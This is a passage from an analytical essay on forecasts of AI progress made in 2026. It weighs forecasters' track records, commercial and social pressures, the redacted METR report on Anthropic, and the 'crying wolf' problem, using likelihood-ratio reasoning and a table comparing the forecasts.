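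Forecasters also still rely on intuition. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model but disagree about when AI will take over programming. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that their biggest difference outside the model is "pure vibes". Kokotajlo feels that coding agents are on track to reach that point in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

### The pressures behind the dates

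The sceptics' best argument is that the old forecasts failed because of the people making them, so a change of method won't help. Researchers still want funding and attention, companies still want investors, and people who expect AI soon are still more likely to work on it. A forecaster under such pressure can choose whichever measurements give an early date. If that date starts to look wrong, they can quietly replace it before it arrives, so they never seem to miss.

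METR's November report illustrates the problem. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it has said some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, and the co-author declined. METR takes no money from the AI companies, and its conflict-of-interest rules would now require a researcher in that situation to step aside.

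OpenAI published a report the same month with richer data, which showed only a small increase in how fast its models were improving on a similar measure. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing fast progress, so that interest alone doesn't explain why the two reports differ.

Todd found that superforecasters, experts and the public had nearly all expected too little progress. This is the usual reply to the sceptics, because constant pressure to exaggerate should make forecasts too early. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, which fits the commercial explanation. In the AI 2027 scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

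This reply is good evidence about test scores and revenue, but weaker evidence about human-level AI. A critic in Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027's score of 65% came mainly from measures such as test results and data-centre construction. The scenario's writers themselves estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted by then. A response on their behalf stressed revenue, which had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Neither side disputes that the scenario did worse on the research boost, the measure closest to its main claim, though METR's later report suggests that the boost has grown quickly.

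The charge of quietly moving dates is easier to answer, because the AI Futures Project announces and explains its revisions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts, but anyone who revises every quarter may never hold a date long enough to miss it. The remedy is to keep and score every version, including the late 2029 forecast that has since been replaced.

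It also helps if forecasters say what should happen before the main event. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. Redwood works out what would have to happen by then and concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

If readers think commercial and social pressure is strong, they should move the likelihood ratio closer to 1. At most, this returns them to the probability they would have had without the forecast.

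### Crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" so often for no reason that the villagers stop coming, and then a wolf eats the sheep. The villagers were right that his shouts carried no information, but they were wrong to treat a worthless alarm as a sign of safety. Suppose a wolf comes on 5% of nights and would kill 100 sheep, and a guard costs as much as two sheep a night. Without a guard, the village loses an average of five sheep a night, so the guard is worth paying for even if nobody shouts.

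The journalist Kevin Roose has said that people who warn about AI have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing systems and the world doesn't end. Their defenders reply that most of the supposed false alarms were not predictions. A call for regulation can make sense even when disaster is unlikely. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not because it expected a catastrophe. Other warnings have deadlines that haven't passed. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a miss before 2043.

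This defence works for many individual cases, but someone who gives a warning without a date can't build up a record of being right, for the same reason that the warning can't become a false alarm. Campaigners have also proposed strict rules for models no larger than some already in public use. People understandably remember these proposals as false alarms, even if the campaigners never predicted a disaster.

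Some of the warnings from November 2026 have dates. Christiano, speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. If he meant 10%, he gave a 90% chance to six months without such a disaster. Someone who saw no danger would have given that outcome nearly 100%, so if it happens, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9 and his credibility should hardly change. If ten such warnings covered ten separate periods and no disaster occurred in any of them, the ratio would be about 0.35, which is a much better reason for doubt.

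The blogger Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, "Past predictive failures are not what is important." He cares about what happens next, and he thinks people should have shortened their timelines months before METR's report, though he worries that some are now overreacting. Readers who can examine the current evidence should give it more weight than an old miss. But when a company redacts that evidence, readers have to rely partly on the judgement of those who saw it, so a forecaster's record still matters.

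### The forecasts of 2026

The year's forecasts seem to differ by more than twenty years, but they concern different events and come with different conditions.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | None clearly stated | Median mid-2028 |
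| Halstead, August | Automated coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Same | 35–65% before 2028 |

An automated coder is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar test for the whole research staff. Neither needs to be able to do a lawyer's or teacher's job, so both could exist well before human-level AI.

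The panel's definition is much stricter because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost. The closest comparison in the table is the forecast for automating all white-collar work.

The median of 2050 also leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

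Suppose a reader starts from the panel's 20% chance by 2039. The survey ended in May, so it doesn't reflect METR's November report. A reader who thinks the report is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2039 as if it isn't should raise the 20% to about 43%. A reader who gives more weight to the redactions and to OpenAI's modest result might use a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, and raise it to 27%. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, offer another reason for the lower ratio: faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. In either case, the reader should not count the AI Futures authors' new dates as separate evidence, because those dates rest largely on the same report.

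The panel's own errors suggest that its range should extend further toward early dates. Its median expert expected the best METR horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Faster progress than expected on software tasks is only weak evidence about all white-collar occupations, so it doesn't justify moving the whole forecast earlier by a fixed amount.

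The AI Futures authors have been wrong in both directions. Progress in 2025 was slower than in their scenario. Then they inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance by November. They tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. By the reasoning in the invented example, they should widen their range after errors like these, but they all now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in a single year. Zvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%, which leaves more room for the latest surprise to be misleading too.

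Their forecast for white-collar work can be tested soon. The authors give a chance of between 35% and 65% that 2027 will end without such AI. Someone who puts the chance of arrival by then at 5% gives that outcome 95%. If it happens, the odds favoring the authors' view over the other should fall by between about a third and nearly two thirds. But if governments or companies deliberately slow development first, the forecast's condition will have failed, and the absence of such AI at the end of 2027 will be little evidence of who was right.
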